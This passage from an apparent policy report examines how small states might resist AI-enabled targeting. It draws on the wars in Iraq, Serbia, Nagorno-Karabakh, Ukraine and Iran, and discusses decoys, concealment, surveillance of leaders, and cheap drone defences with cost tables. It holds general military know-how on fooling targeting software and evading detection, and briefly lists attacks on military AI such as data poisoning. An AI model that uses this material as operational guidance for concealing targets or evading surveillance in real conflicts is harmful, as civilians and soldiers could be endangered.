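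### Iraq and Serbia under precision bombing

Iraq had one of the world's largest armies when the American-led coalition began bombing it in January 1991. The coalition had stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and laser-guided bombs, although guided weapons made up less than a tenth of what it dropped. Iraqi crews buried their tanks in the sand up to the turret, which would have protected them well against an army on the ground. But at night the metal stayed warmer than the desert, so aircraft with infrared sensors could find the tanks and hit them one at a time. After 38 days of bombing, the ground offensive took about 100 hours to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

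Iraq had more success with its mobile Scud missiles. Crews hid the launchers, set out decoys, and drove out to fire and left within minutes. Coalition pilots flew well over a thousand missions against the launchers, but the US Air Force's survey of the war couldn't confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single one. Iraq fired nearly 90 missiles at Israel and the Gulf states but still lost Kuwait.

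In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to force its troops out of Kosovo. Serbian air-defence crews turned on their radars only briefly and moved often. They shot down just two piloted aircraft, one of them an F-117 stealth aircraft, but the threat kept NATO planes so high that pilots struggled to tell tanks from wooden decoys. NATO later reported hitting 93 tanks, but a US Air Force team that searched the ground reportedly found 14 wrecks. Serbian troops may have removed some before the team arrived, but most of the army had clearly survived.

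Serbia still gave up Kosovo. NATO had moved on to bombing bridges, refineries and the electricity grid, Russia had stopped backing the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, and a ground invasion was starting to look possible. Historians disagree about which of these mattered most. Hiding the army had not protected the country, because NATO could still bomb infrastructure that couldn't be moved.

The methods that protected Iraq's Scud launchers and the Serbian tanks probably work less well now. In 1991 a satellite or pilot might see the flash of a launch, but the launcher had usually gone before anyone could hit it. AI-enabled targeting shortens the delay between detection and strike. Power stations and bridges are no less exposed than they were, and a small country may depend on only one or two of them.

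### Armenia and Azerbaijan's drones

In *The Melians' Revenge*, Hammes (2019) expected small, smart and cheap weapons to give small states combat power that only major powers had possessed. Mauro Gilli was more skeptical about drones that same year. In the interview with Gady, he said that the debate on drone warfare had almost faded away, and he argued that drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures and needed communications that most countries lacked.

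When war broke out over Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020, Azerbaijan had oil and gas money and was spending about three times as much on its armed forces as Armenia. It had bought armed drones from Turkey and Israel, while Armenian forces relied largely on Soviet-era air defences meant for bigger and faster aircraft. Azerbaijan flew old, unpiloted biplanes over the front, and when Armenian crews fired at them, drones located and struck the launchers. Drones then attacked tanks and guns or directed artillery onto them. Researchers who examined photographs and videos confirmed that Armenian forces lost more than 200 tanks, some destroyed and some captured.

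After 44 days of fighting, Armenia accepted a ceasefire and gave up most of the disputed territory. Azerbaijan took the rest in one day in 2023. Russia, Armenia's treaty ally, brokered the ceasefire but did not fight, because its promise to defend Armenia did not extend to Nagorno-Karabakh.

Some of Armenia's losses followed from its own choices. It had recently bought four modern Russian fighter jets, but its prime minister later admitted that it had no missiles for them, and they took no part in the war. Horowitz warned about imitating stronger armed forces, and this purchase looks like an example. Many Armenian vehicles also sat in trenches with no overhead cover.

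Cheap, accurate weapons mattered in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, as Hammes had predicted, but Azerbaijan, the richer side, had more of them. The Gillis were right that few countries could develop reliable drones, but Azerbaijan could buy them abroad. Drones did not win the war alone, since Azerbaijani infantry took the key town of Shusha on foot, partly in fog.

Armenia's case is the closest of these to what most small states face. Neither Armenia nor Azerbaijan was a great power, and the drones had human pilots and little automation by the standards of 2026. A state with a similar dispute should assume that its neighbour can buy something better than Azerbaijan had.

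### Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons opened a wider gap than torpedoes or drones did, and most countries never tried to close it. Japan, Germany and others accepted the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. A few countries, including France, India and Pakistan, built their own bomb. Countries in Latin America, Africa, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia and Central Asia signed treaties making their regions nuclear-weapon-free zones. Nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

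Relying on an ally for protection is the earlier response with the clearest AI counterpart. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons sided with the United States instead and accepted the obligations of an alliance, as the Strategic Studies Quarterly review notes. A protector can keep its nuclear warheads at home and still deter an attack on its ally, but helping an ally against AI-assisted hacking or targeting means continually sharing data, software and technicians. The protector could cut back this help without openly breaking a promise.

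Building a second-rate version makes much less sense for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Horowitz expects latecomers to keep finding nuclear weapons worthwhile as their cost falls, because even a rudimentary one is enormously powerful. A bomb of 1945 design could still destroy a city, whereas an AI model from 2023 would be of little use for breaking into a network that a 2026 model had already checked for weaknesses. The older model could still do work that doesn't get harder as the opponent's model improves, such as translating documents or sorting the state's own satellite images. So a national AI programme a few years behind the frontier may be worth having, but it won't deter anyone the way a small nuclear arsenal does.

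A regional ban on military AI would be harder to verify than a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Horowitz points out that an autonomous version of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, would look the same from outside as the remotely piloted one. Much of the software would also run in data centres outside the region. A group of countries could still bind its own members, as the parties to the landmine treaty did without the United States, Russia or China.

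Several industrial countries had bargaining power in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they could have built nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers wanted to prevent it. Few states today could train a frontier model, so most would gain little from Washington or Beijing by promising not to. Such a promise would also be harder to verify. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container, but a model is a file that someone can copy in secret, so the closest equivalents they could monitor are advanced chips and large data centres.

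Together, the papers by Kreps and colleagues argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI of human-level generality. They suggest other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. For states outside it, such a cartel might resemble the group of countries that controls nuclear exports, with rules on access that they had little part in writing.

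### Depending on another country's technology

The American armed forces built the satellite navigation system GPS and let everyone use it free, but until May 2000 they deliberately degraded the civilian signal, limiting its accuracy to about 100 metres. European governments disliked relying on a signal that Washington could degrade. The European Union approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002 despite American objections. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, years late and at a cost of around 10 billion euros.

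Most countries can't spend fourteen years and 10 billion euros on a satellite navigation system, but they didn't have to, because an ordinary receiver can now use the American, European, Russian and Chinese signals without permission from any of those governments. A small state that uses all four systems is much less vulnerable to one government restricting its signal, although a jammer close to the receiver can still block all four at once.

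Commercial AI is easier to withhold than satellite navigation, because a satellite broadcasts to everyone below it, while a company that runs a model in its own data centres knows its customers and can refuse any of them. Washington showed in June 2026 that it was willing to restrict foreign access to two advanced models. A European or regional alternative would also become outdated faster than Galileo. Ships can still find their position with a ten-year-old navigation satellite, but the builders of a substitute AI model would have to replace it every year or so to stay close to the frontier.

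The American attempt to control encryption had the opposite result. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and exported software generally used keys of only 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 40-bit key allows about a trillion possibilities and a 128-bit key about 3 × 10³⁸. A trillion is few enough that in 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with spare computer time.

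Foreigners soon obtained strong encryption despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies spread abroad over the internet. Supporters exported later versions as printed books, which the controls didn't cover, and scanned the pages in Europe. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government dropped most of the controls the next year.

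The controls on encryption failed because the mathematics was public and foreign programmers could write their own software for ordinary computers. An open-weight model is similar in that nobody can take it back once people have downloaded it. But running a large one takes expensive chips, and very few organisations can pay to train its successor. Weaker states therefore have good reason to expect that they can keep the models already in circulation, but much less reason to expect a steady supply of new ones.

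Accepting the weaker export version also left a lasting vulnerability. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules changed, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could get modern browsers to use them. A government whose ministries rely on a deliberately limited foreign AI system could have the same trouble getting rid of it.

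## Avoiding detection and targeting

AI targeting software can only use what someone has photographed, intercepted or stolen. A state that can't match the software can still limit the information that reaches it. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes several ways to attack a military AI system, including stealing the model, corrupting its training data, blinding its sensors and damaging its data centres. Most small armed forces can't reach an American data centre, but they can park a launcher under a roof or keep an officer's phone number out of a civilian database.

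### What the attacker's software needs

To find an air-defence battery that guards a small country's capital, an attacker needs sensors, such as radar or cameras on satellites and drones. Nets, roofs and tunnels block some of these, though a net that hides a vehicle from a camera may not hide its heat. Spreading the battery's vehicles over several sites, known as dispersal, limits what the attacker gains by finding one of them. Decoys work when the sensor detects them but the software or the analyst mistakes them for real equipment.

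A government can check its own camouflage by buying commercial satellite images of its bases. It should do so in peacetime, because the images may be unavailable during a war. Gupta reports that the American firm Planet Labs withheld images of the conflict zone during the Iran war at the White House's request.

Radios and phones can give away a position even when nobody can read the messages. Units can stay off the air and send orders by cable or courier, which is slower. Older technology isn't automatically safer. The Lebanese armed group Hezbollah used pagers partly to avoid phone tracking, and Israel booby-trapped thousands of the group's pagers and radios in a secret project that took years. The project cost $300 million, according to *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), a Financial Times investigation reprinted by The News International.

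Software that has monitored a base for months can learn its normal patterns of activity and flag changes. Israel took care over its own patterns before it attacked Iran. According to NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), its generals kept their cars out of their usual spots at headquarters that night. American warplanes sat in southern Israel as a distraction while Israeli jets prepared to leave from the north.

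Civilian records, including payroll, health and phone data, can also reveal which unit someone serves in and where they live. In 2018 a public map from the fitness app Strava turned out to show the outlines of military bases, because soldiers had recorded their runs. Armed forces therefore have reason to keep soldiers' units and addresses out of databases that many civilian officials and contractors can open.

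The attacker also has to strike before the target moves. A crew that moves every few hours is fairly safe from an attacker that takes a day to plan a strike. If the attacker needs only minutes, the crew has to move far more often, which wears out people and vehicles and gives drones more movement to detect.

### How many strikes decoys waste

Suppose a country has 100 real missile launchers and 400 decoys, and the attacker can see all 500. The attacker's software recognises 90 per cent of the real launchers and mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for real ones. (Insiders alleged a similar error rate for Lavender, although sorting people is a different task.) If the attacker strikes everything the software labels a launcher, and every strike destroys its target, it destroys 90 launchers and 40 decoys. It therefore wastes 40 of its 130 strikes, or 31 per cent.

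More convincing decoys waste more strikes:

| Decoys mistaken for launchers | Total strikes | Wasted strikes | Time at 100 targets a day | Time at 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 130 | 40 (31%) | 1.3 days | 3 hours |
| 50% | 290 | 200 (69%) | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 90% | 450 | 360 (80%) | 4.5 days | 11 hours |

The attacker destroys the same 90 launchers in every row. Decoys save launchers only if the attacker runs out of time or weapons first. Before Maven, the United States could hit fewer than 100 targets a day, according to a book by Katrina Manson that Feldstein quotes. At 100 targets a day, the 360 strikes wasted on the best decoys take 3.6 days, during which launchers can fire and move and crews can put up new decoys. At 1,000 targets a day, the same strikes take less than nine hours.

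The strike rate also changes how many decoys a country needs. If the software can't tell decoys from launchers at all, half the launchers will survive the day when there are twice as many objects as strikes. Against 100 strikes a day, that takes 200 objects, 100 of them decoys. Against 1,000, it takes 1,900 decoys, and at the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day, it takes 580. If the software mistakes only 10 per cent of decoys for launchers, as in the first row, keeping half the launchers through 1,000 strikes a day takes 17,100 decoys, so improving the decoys may be a better investment than building more.

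These calculations favour the attacker because they assume it finds every launcher and spends a whole day's strikes on launchers alone, neither of which would happen. Real software may also make more mistakes than the calculations allow for. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. Newer models are probably more accurate.

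An attacker may run out of weapons before it runs out of time. The United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iran, roughly ten times what it buys in a year, so wasting 400 on decoys would use up about four years' purchases. But once US aircraft can fly freely over a country, they can drop guided bombs that cost a small fraction as much. Decoys are therefore more useful to a country whose air defences can keep aircraft at a distance.

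### Decoys and drones in Ukraine

In 2022 Ukraine deployed wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher. Within a few weeks the decoys had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles, according to an unnamed Ukrainian official quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine 'lures' Russian missiles with wooden decoys resembling HIMARS* (2022). Euromaidan Press (2024) reported that Russian bloggers later described a captured mock radar as extremely realistic.

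Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* notes that Russia has claimed to have destroyed up to ten Patriot air-defence systems, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025. The article attributes this discrepancy to decoys. That may be right, but Russia could also have exaggerated or counted single launchers as whole systems. The 2022 success is also weak evidence of how wooden launchers would fare against current AI.

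Near the front in Ukraine, drones now watch almost constantly. *Lessons That Transfer* (2026), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, describes a "kill zone" ten to thirty kilometres deep where it is difficult to achieve surprise or concentrate troops. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* finds that neither side has managed to gather enough troops or vehicles within 30 kilometres of the front for a breakthrough. Since 2025, Russia has mostly attacked by sending one to three infantrymen at a time to slip through. Troops on both sides need cover even to bring up supplies, and War on the Rocks recommends tunnels and anti-drone nets strung over roads.

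Dispersal may protect soldiers less than it seems to. According to an article in the online Small Wars Journal, Ukraine reported high numbers of drone kills from October to December, just when Russian dispersal should have helped most. The article notes that better drone production or winter conditions could explain this. But when drones are cheap and plentiful, spreading out no longer makes each soldier too small a target to be worth attacking.

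Constant observation still helps a defender overall, because an attacker that can't gather its forces struggles to take ground. A small country would benefit only if it could keep enough drones in the air, and it would have far less land than Ukraine to give up while it learned how.

### The survival of Iran's launch sites

By early May 2026 Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to classified American assessments described in The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). It still had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and 70 per cent of its prewar missiles. About 90 per cent of its underground storage and launch sites were at least partly working.

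Earlier estimates were much lower. In mid-March, Israeli officials said they had destroyed about two-thirds of the launchers, and The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) noted that another week of intensive bombing had barely changed the figure. In early April, American intelligence thought roughly half the launchers were intact, while Israel counted only 20 to 25 per cent as operational. Israel left out launchers trapped in tunnels and caves, according to Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Each count is reasonable for a different purpose, because a trapped launcher can't fire now but may be able to later.

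The 70 per cent figure for missiles needs more caution. Iran had fired over 1,300 missiles by the April ceasefire. Even if bombing destroyed none and Iran built none, it would have needed about 4,300 missiles before the war for those 1,300 to be 30 per cent of its stock. Feldstein gives a prewar range of 2,500 to 4,000 ballistic missiles. The American figure also includes some cruise missiles, which may explain part of the difference.

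Some reports of destroyed launchers are also doubtful. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found decoys and obsolete launchers among the targets in Israeli footage. Stories about Iranian deception are no more reliable. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) reported that the videos of inflatable Iranian tanks that spread online in March were AI fakes.

Depth protected Iran's underground missile sites, as did a US shortage of bunker-busting bombs. The Pentagon wanted to save these bombs for possible wars with China and North Korea, so it often blocked tunnel entrances instead of trying to destroy what was inside. Iranian crews then dug the entrances open again, and residents quoted in The Irish Times' *Inside Iran's underground missile cities* (2026) saw launches from bombed sites within hours. Moving launchers around also helped. Experts cited in the Financial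 Times' *How Iran Keeps Firing Missiles Under Bombardment* thought most of the fire came from mobile launchers, not from fixed positions in the underground bases.

The April ceasefire did not last. The United States bombed Iran again for nearly two weeks in July, according to ABC News' *Airstrikes have paused and talks are pressing forward* (2026), and Iran fired at several countries that host American bases. In November, after months of AI-assisted surveillance, American intelligence estimated that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reported that officials had low confidence in this estimate because the missiles are hard to track. Croucher (2026), in *How Iran can still build missiles*, adds that Iran was making up to 50 more a month, about half its prewar rate.

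Iran is large and mountainous and has decades of experience digging metro lines and road tunnels. Even there, bases near the western border were more vulnerable than those farther inland, because drones could wait overhead for launchers to come out. A small, flat country might have no location as safe as central Iran. An attacking neighbour with only one war to plan for would also have less reason to save its best bombs.

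### How Israel found Iran's leaders

Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first morning of the war. By late March, Israel claimed to have killed more than 250 other senior officials, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026).

Years earlier, Israel had hacked nearly all the traffic cameras in Tehran. One showed where the bodyguards of senior officials parked near Khamenei's compound. Israel used algorithms to work out from this and other data the guards' addresses, working hours and routes, and whom each one protected. Analysts also mapped who was in contact with whom, to identify people who mattered more than their titles suggested. For much of the previous year, Israel had followed the near-weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers.

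Iran had made some of Israel's surveillance easier by routing the country's internet traffic through a few central hubs. It did this so that it could cut off protesters, but its own officials' messages passed through the same hubs. In 2025 it restricted phone use by its leaders' guards, but they checked their phones when their shifts ended. Israel also got into security databases that listed where leaders would go in an emergency.

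A new AI system searched all this material, and Israeli officials call it one of the most important advances in espionage of the past decade. Finding Khamenei also took intercepted data, which indicated that the meeting on 28 February was going ahead, and a CIA human source who could confirm it. Israel then disrupted about a dozen phone towers nearby so that nobody could warn the guards. Most of these details come from unnamed officials, and Israel benefits if its enemies believe it can see everything. Kang and Mednick (2026), in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, got a similar account of the cameras from two people with knowledge of the operation.

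Khamenei could have avoided this strike. He had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not have reached, according to one person interviewed by the Financial Times, but he met his advisers above ground when war was clearly close. A few days later Israel bombed the building in Qom where the assembly that chooses the supreme leader was expected to meet. The members had met online and were unharmed. Bunkers do not guarantee safety, though. In 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, by dropping as many as 80 bombs on his underground hideout.

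Iran kept fighting partly because it had prepared to lose its leaders. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) argues that dispersed command, which Iran put into effect only after its losses in June 2025, let it sustain operations on several fronts. Small states could copy this approach, since delegating authority in advance costs far less than building tunnels. But a local commander may fire while the government is trying to arrange a ceasefire.

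### Surveillance before a war

Israel collected much of this information in peacetime, and Iran had plenty of warning. Hackers had broken into Tehran's cameras repeatedly since 2021, and in September 2025 a senior member of parliament said publicly that Israel controlled the cameras at every intersection. Iran kept them running because it also used them against protesters and women who did not cover their hair.

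City cameras are hard to secure anywhere. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* explains that many brands share the same flawed Chinese-made software. Cameras on closed government networks may not require passwords, because the designers assumed no intruder would reach them. Some cameras also recognise faces or number plates themselves, so an intruder gets the analysis along with the video.

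Both third parties and the supplier can spy through a foreign-built system. Iran often relied on Chinese-made equipment, and Israel exploited it. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had built and equipped, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. A poor city that accepts a subsidised camera system could at least keep the cameras away from barracks and ministers' homes, and delete old footage so that nobody can steal it.

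Phone networks have a similar weakness. In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones in Greece, including the prime minister's, by activating wiretapping functions that the network equipment's manufacturer had included for police use. Commercial spyware infects the phone itself and can read messages and turn on the microphone. In 2022 Spain disclosed that someone had infected the phones of its prime minister and defence minister with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. Ministers are safer if they and their bodyguards leave their phones at home during sensitive meetings.

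Foreign cloud companies may hold even more revealing data. The US CLOUD Act covers data that American companies hold abroad, but it works through warrants and other legal orders in criminal investigations, so it is poorly suited to choosing military targets. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has given American intelligence agencies broader powers to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Switching to Chinese providers would not remove the risk, because China's National Intelligence Law requires them to cooperate with the security services.

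A government can protect stored data by encrypting it and keeping the keys, but a cloud AI service usually has to read the data to process it. Data kept at home can be destroyed in an attack, so Ukraine moved government data to foreign clouds around the time of the 2022 invasion to protect it from Russian missiles. Where to keep a record depends on whether its loss or its exposure would do more harm. Losing a land register could be disastrous, but a foreign government gains little by reading it, whereas a list of soldiers' addresses is dangerous if an enemy obtains it.

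### Better models, slower forces and danger to civilians

Better models will probably defeat some of these methods. A wooden launcher may look right in a photograph, but it gives off no engine heat and sends no radio signals, and nobody delivers fuel to it. Software that compares several kinds of data can detect these differences, so decoy makers will have to imitate more of what a real launcher does, at greater cost. They can test a decoy against open-weight vision models, but not against the attacker's own system.

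Routines are likely to become harder to hide first, because AI has improved most on human analysts at finding faint connections across many records. Deep tunnels should stay useful longer, because although software may locate a tunnel from the lorries that carry away the rock, the attacker still needs a bomb that can reach the launcher inside.

Hiding also slows a country's own forces. The Pentagon said in March that Iranian missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent since the start of the war. The June 2025 war had shown the same weakness. *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), from the American think tank FPRI, found that Israeli aircraft hit launchers as they left their tunnels and trapped the remaining missiles inside, because Iran's air defences couldn't protect them. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says burying missiles preserves them for later rounds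 of fighting, but a country that does this is assuming there will be later rounds. A small country facing an invasion that could be over in a week can't assume that. It needs some launchers that can fire on the first day, even if that means losing more of them.

Some ways of confusing the attacker's software can endanger civilians. The law of war allows camouflage and decoys, but it forbids perfidy, which includes pretending to be a civilian in order to kill or capture an enemy. It also requires armed forces to avoid, as far as they can, placing military targets in densely populated areas. If the software mistakes a wooden dummy launcher in an empty field for a real one, the attacker wastes a missile on the field. But if the defender disguises a real launcher as a delivery lorry, the attacker learns that any delivery lorry may be a launcher, and an attacker that can hit 1,000 targets a day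 may then start hitting lorries.

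## Defence with large numbers of cheap weapons

Hiding can save a country's missile launchers, but it does not stop an army from crossing the border. To stop an invasion, a small state needs weapons cheap enough to lose by the thousand. Michael Horowitz calls large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons "precise mass". In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn expect weak states, strong states and armed groups to use them.

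Accurate strikes used to be expensive. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) explains that a country needed satellites or aircraft to find a target, a bomber or submarine to carry the weapon, a guided bomb or missile, and staff who could coordinate them. Today satellite navigation is free, private companies sell satellite images, and the consumer electronics industry makes suitable motors, cameras and chips. The Iranian Shahed-136, a drone that flies into its target and explodes, costs $20,000 to $50,000 and has a range of up to 2,000 kilometres.

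### Making an invasion fail

Cheap weapons suit deterrence by denial because an invader has to come to them. Its tanks must use certain roads and its ships must approach certain beaches, and the defender has had years to study both. The defender can mine the approaches, hide anti-ship missiles on trucks along the coast and give attack drones to small teams inland.

Large numbers also make the attacker's fast targeting less useful. A thousand strikes a day is enough to hit every air base and missile battery in a small country. At that rate, hitting 20,000 drone crews in barns and basements once each would take 20 days, assuming the attacker could find them. A guided bomb also costs more than most of the drones it would destroy.

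Ukraine used a similar defence at sea. It had almost no navy when Russia invaded in 2022, but it sank the cruiser *Moskva* with two missiles fired from the shore and later attacked other ships with explosive drone boats. Russia withdrew most of its fleet from the western Black Sea, never landed troops at Odesa, and could not stop Ukraine from resuming grain shipments from the port in 2023. Turkey helped by closing the straits to warships, which kept Russia from replacing its losses.

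On land, drones now make more than 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, according to the former Ukrainian defence minister quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). Their share of casualties seems to be lower. *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) discusses an estimate of about 70 per cent.

This is good evidence that cheap weapons can slow an invasion, but much weaker evidence that they can deter one. Ukraine had hardly any of this drone industry in February 2022, so Russia never had to weigh it before attacking. A state that wants to deter an attack has to show some of its weapons, perhaps in public exercises, while hiding where it keeps the rest.

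### How much AI the weapons need

Many of these weapons need no AI. A sea mine explodes when a ship touches it or passes close by, and a basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch. The small attack drones used near the front usually have a human pilot, who steers using video from the drone's camera.

AI helps most at the end of the flight, when jamming is likely to cut the pilot's connection. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards the vehicle. Feldstein told Bateman that such a system costs between $100 and $400. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes more advanced software that recognises targets itself and can lock on from up to two kilometres away.

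AI models for narrow tasks such as homing and image recognition run on small, inexpensive chips inside the drone. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that these tasks need little processing power or memory and no connection to a data centre. A state without frontier AI can therefore use these models, and a foreign supplier can't switch them off by closing an account.

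In 2024 only about 10,000 (0.4 per cent) of Ukraine's 2.4 million drones used AI. According to an estimate reported by Breaking Defense (2025), the armed forces wanted AI in at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, and AI-guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit their targets. If half of a fleet improves that much, the whole fleet hits two to two and a half times as many targets. Trench Art, an online publication, reports that AI guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range ones in 2026, but it's unclear whether Ukraine met the target of half.

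Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon as long as the pilot chooses the target, but a future ban might cover drones that choose their own targets.

### What it costs to stop a Shahed

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spent on it, so a high ratio is bad for the defender. In the 2026 war, Gulf states used some of the world's most expensive air defences against Shahed drones. A Patriot PAC-3 interceptor costs about $3.7 million, and Feldstein writes that crews normally fire two at each target. Stopping one drone this way costs $7.4 million, which is 148 times the price of a $50,000 Shahed and 370 times the price of a $20,000 one.

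Ukraine stops Shaheds with small, fast drones that pilots fly into them. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* puts their price at $2,000 to $4,000 and their success rate above 60 per cent. One common model, the Sting, costs about $2,300 (Rushton 2026, *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*). If each Sting has a 60 per cent chance of success, a crew that keeps launching them until one hits will use 1.67 per Shahed on average, at a cost of about $3,800. The Coyote, an American interceptor, costs more, at $125,000 according to Horowitz and Kahn.

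| Defence | Cost per Shahed stopped | Ratio if the Shahed cost $50,000 | Ratio if it cost $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Patriot PAC-3s | $7.4 million | 148 | 370 |
| One Coyote | $125,000 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Interceptor drones, 60% success | $3,800 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The first two rows assume that the defence always works.

Iran launched about 4,400 drones before the April ceasefire. Firing two Patriots at each would have required 8,800 missiles costing $32.6 billion, and Lockheed Martin made only about 600 in 2025. Interceptor drones would have cost about $17 million, but trained crews would have had to be in place wherever they were needed.

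The Gulf states did not fire Patriots at every drone. Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, reports that defenders used more than 800 Patriots in three days, equal to sixteen months of production. But Iran also fired over 500 ballistic missiles in the first week, and firing two Patriots at each of 400 missiles would account for 800. A ballistic missile costs Iran $1 million to $2 million, so two Patriots cost between 3.7 and 7.4 times as much as the missile they are fired at. Cheap interceptor drones cannot replace Patriots against ballistic missiles because they are far too slow to catch them.

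The ratio also leaves out the value of the attacker's target. Iranian strikes destroyed a $300 million American radar in Jordan. Spending $7.4 million to protect such a radar from a single drone makes financial sense if it reduces the chance of losing the radar by more than 2.5 percentage points. Protecting an empty $1 million warehouse the same way would cost more than the warehouse is worth. Even for the radar, a commander with few Patriots left might do better to save them for a ballistic missile that nothing else can stop.

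A poor country may be unable to pay for a Patriot even when firing it is worth the cost. An entire annual military budget of $500 million would buy enough Patriots to engage 67 Shaheds. Interceptor drones are affordable, but the table leaves out some of their costs. Their range is short, so the country needs crews near every important power station and port, and it pays them whether or not an attack comes. It also needs radars or microphones to detect Shaheds in time. At roughly 180 kilometres an hour, a Shahed crosses 50 kilometres in 17 minutes, which may be all the warning a small country gets.

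### Ukraine's drone industry and the Gulf

Estimates of Ukraine's drone output vary widely. Feldstein gives 3 million for 2025 and a plan for more than 7 million in 2026, though in the conversation with Bateman he put the 2025 figure at around 4.5 million. In June 2026 a senior defence ministry official spoke of 4 million a year (Korshak, 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*). Six weeks later President Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Some of these figures may refer to what factories could make, and others to what the army received.

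Purchases have risen fast. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones by October as in the same period of 2025. That is an increase of almost 270 per cent, not the 370 per cent in the headline, and it covers deliveries to one agency rather than national production. If total output had grown at the same rate from 3 million a year, it would be about 11 million, so Zelensky's figure is plausible.

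Few small states could do the same. Ukraine could convert factories that already made tanks and other vehicles, and it has received a great deal of foreign money. The European Union paid it 1.2 billion euros for drones and missiles in one instalment in October 2026. Ten million drones a year along a front of about 1,200 kilometres is roughly 8,300 per kilometre. At that density, a country with a 100-kilometre border would need 830,000 a year. At $500 each, a common price for a simple attack drone, they would cost about $415 million, more than many lower-income states spend on their entire armed forces. A lower-income state could keep a smaller stock for the first weeks of a war, but it would then need a way to get more.

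Ukraine now exports its expertise in countering Shahed drones. It sent advisers to the UAE, Qatar and Jordan during the Iran war and has since signed ten-year drone agreements with Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, according to the Washington Institute's *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership*. Ukrainian specialists also helped to defend American bases in the region.

The UAE detected 1,422 drones in the first eight days of March, about two-thirds of those recorded across the Gulf. It then secured exclusive rights in the Gulf to interceptors made by the Ukrainian firm Skyfall. *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (Intelligence Online, 2026) reported in April that a severe shortage of operators and incomplete integration with other defences were delaying the first deliveries. The UAE is one of the richest states in the world and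 still had trouble finding crews quickly, so poorer states should train theirs before they need them.

### Taiwan, the Baltic states and Sudan

Taiwan had discussed this kind of defence for years before the war in Ukraine. Admiral Lee Hsi-min, who led its armed forces from 2017 to 2019, wanted large numbers of small weapons that could survive China's first bombardment and sink an invasion fleet near the coast. In 2020 the United States approved the sale to Taiwan of 400 Harpoon anti-ship missiles and 100 truck-mounted launchers for $2.4 billion. That is about $6 million per missile, including launchers, radars and training, which is cheap only compared with the ships the missiles threaten.

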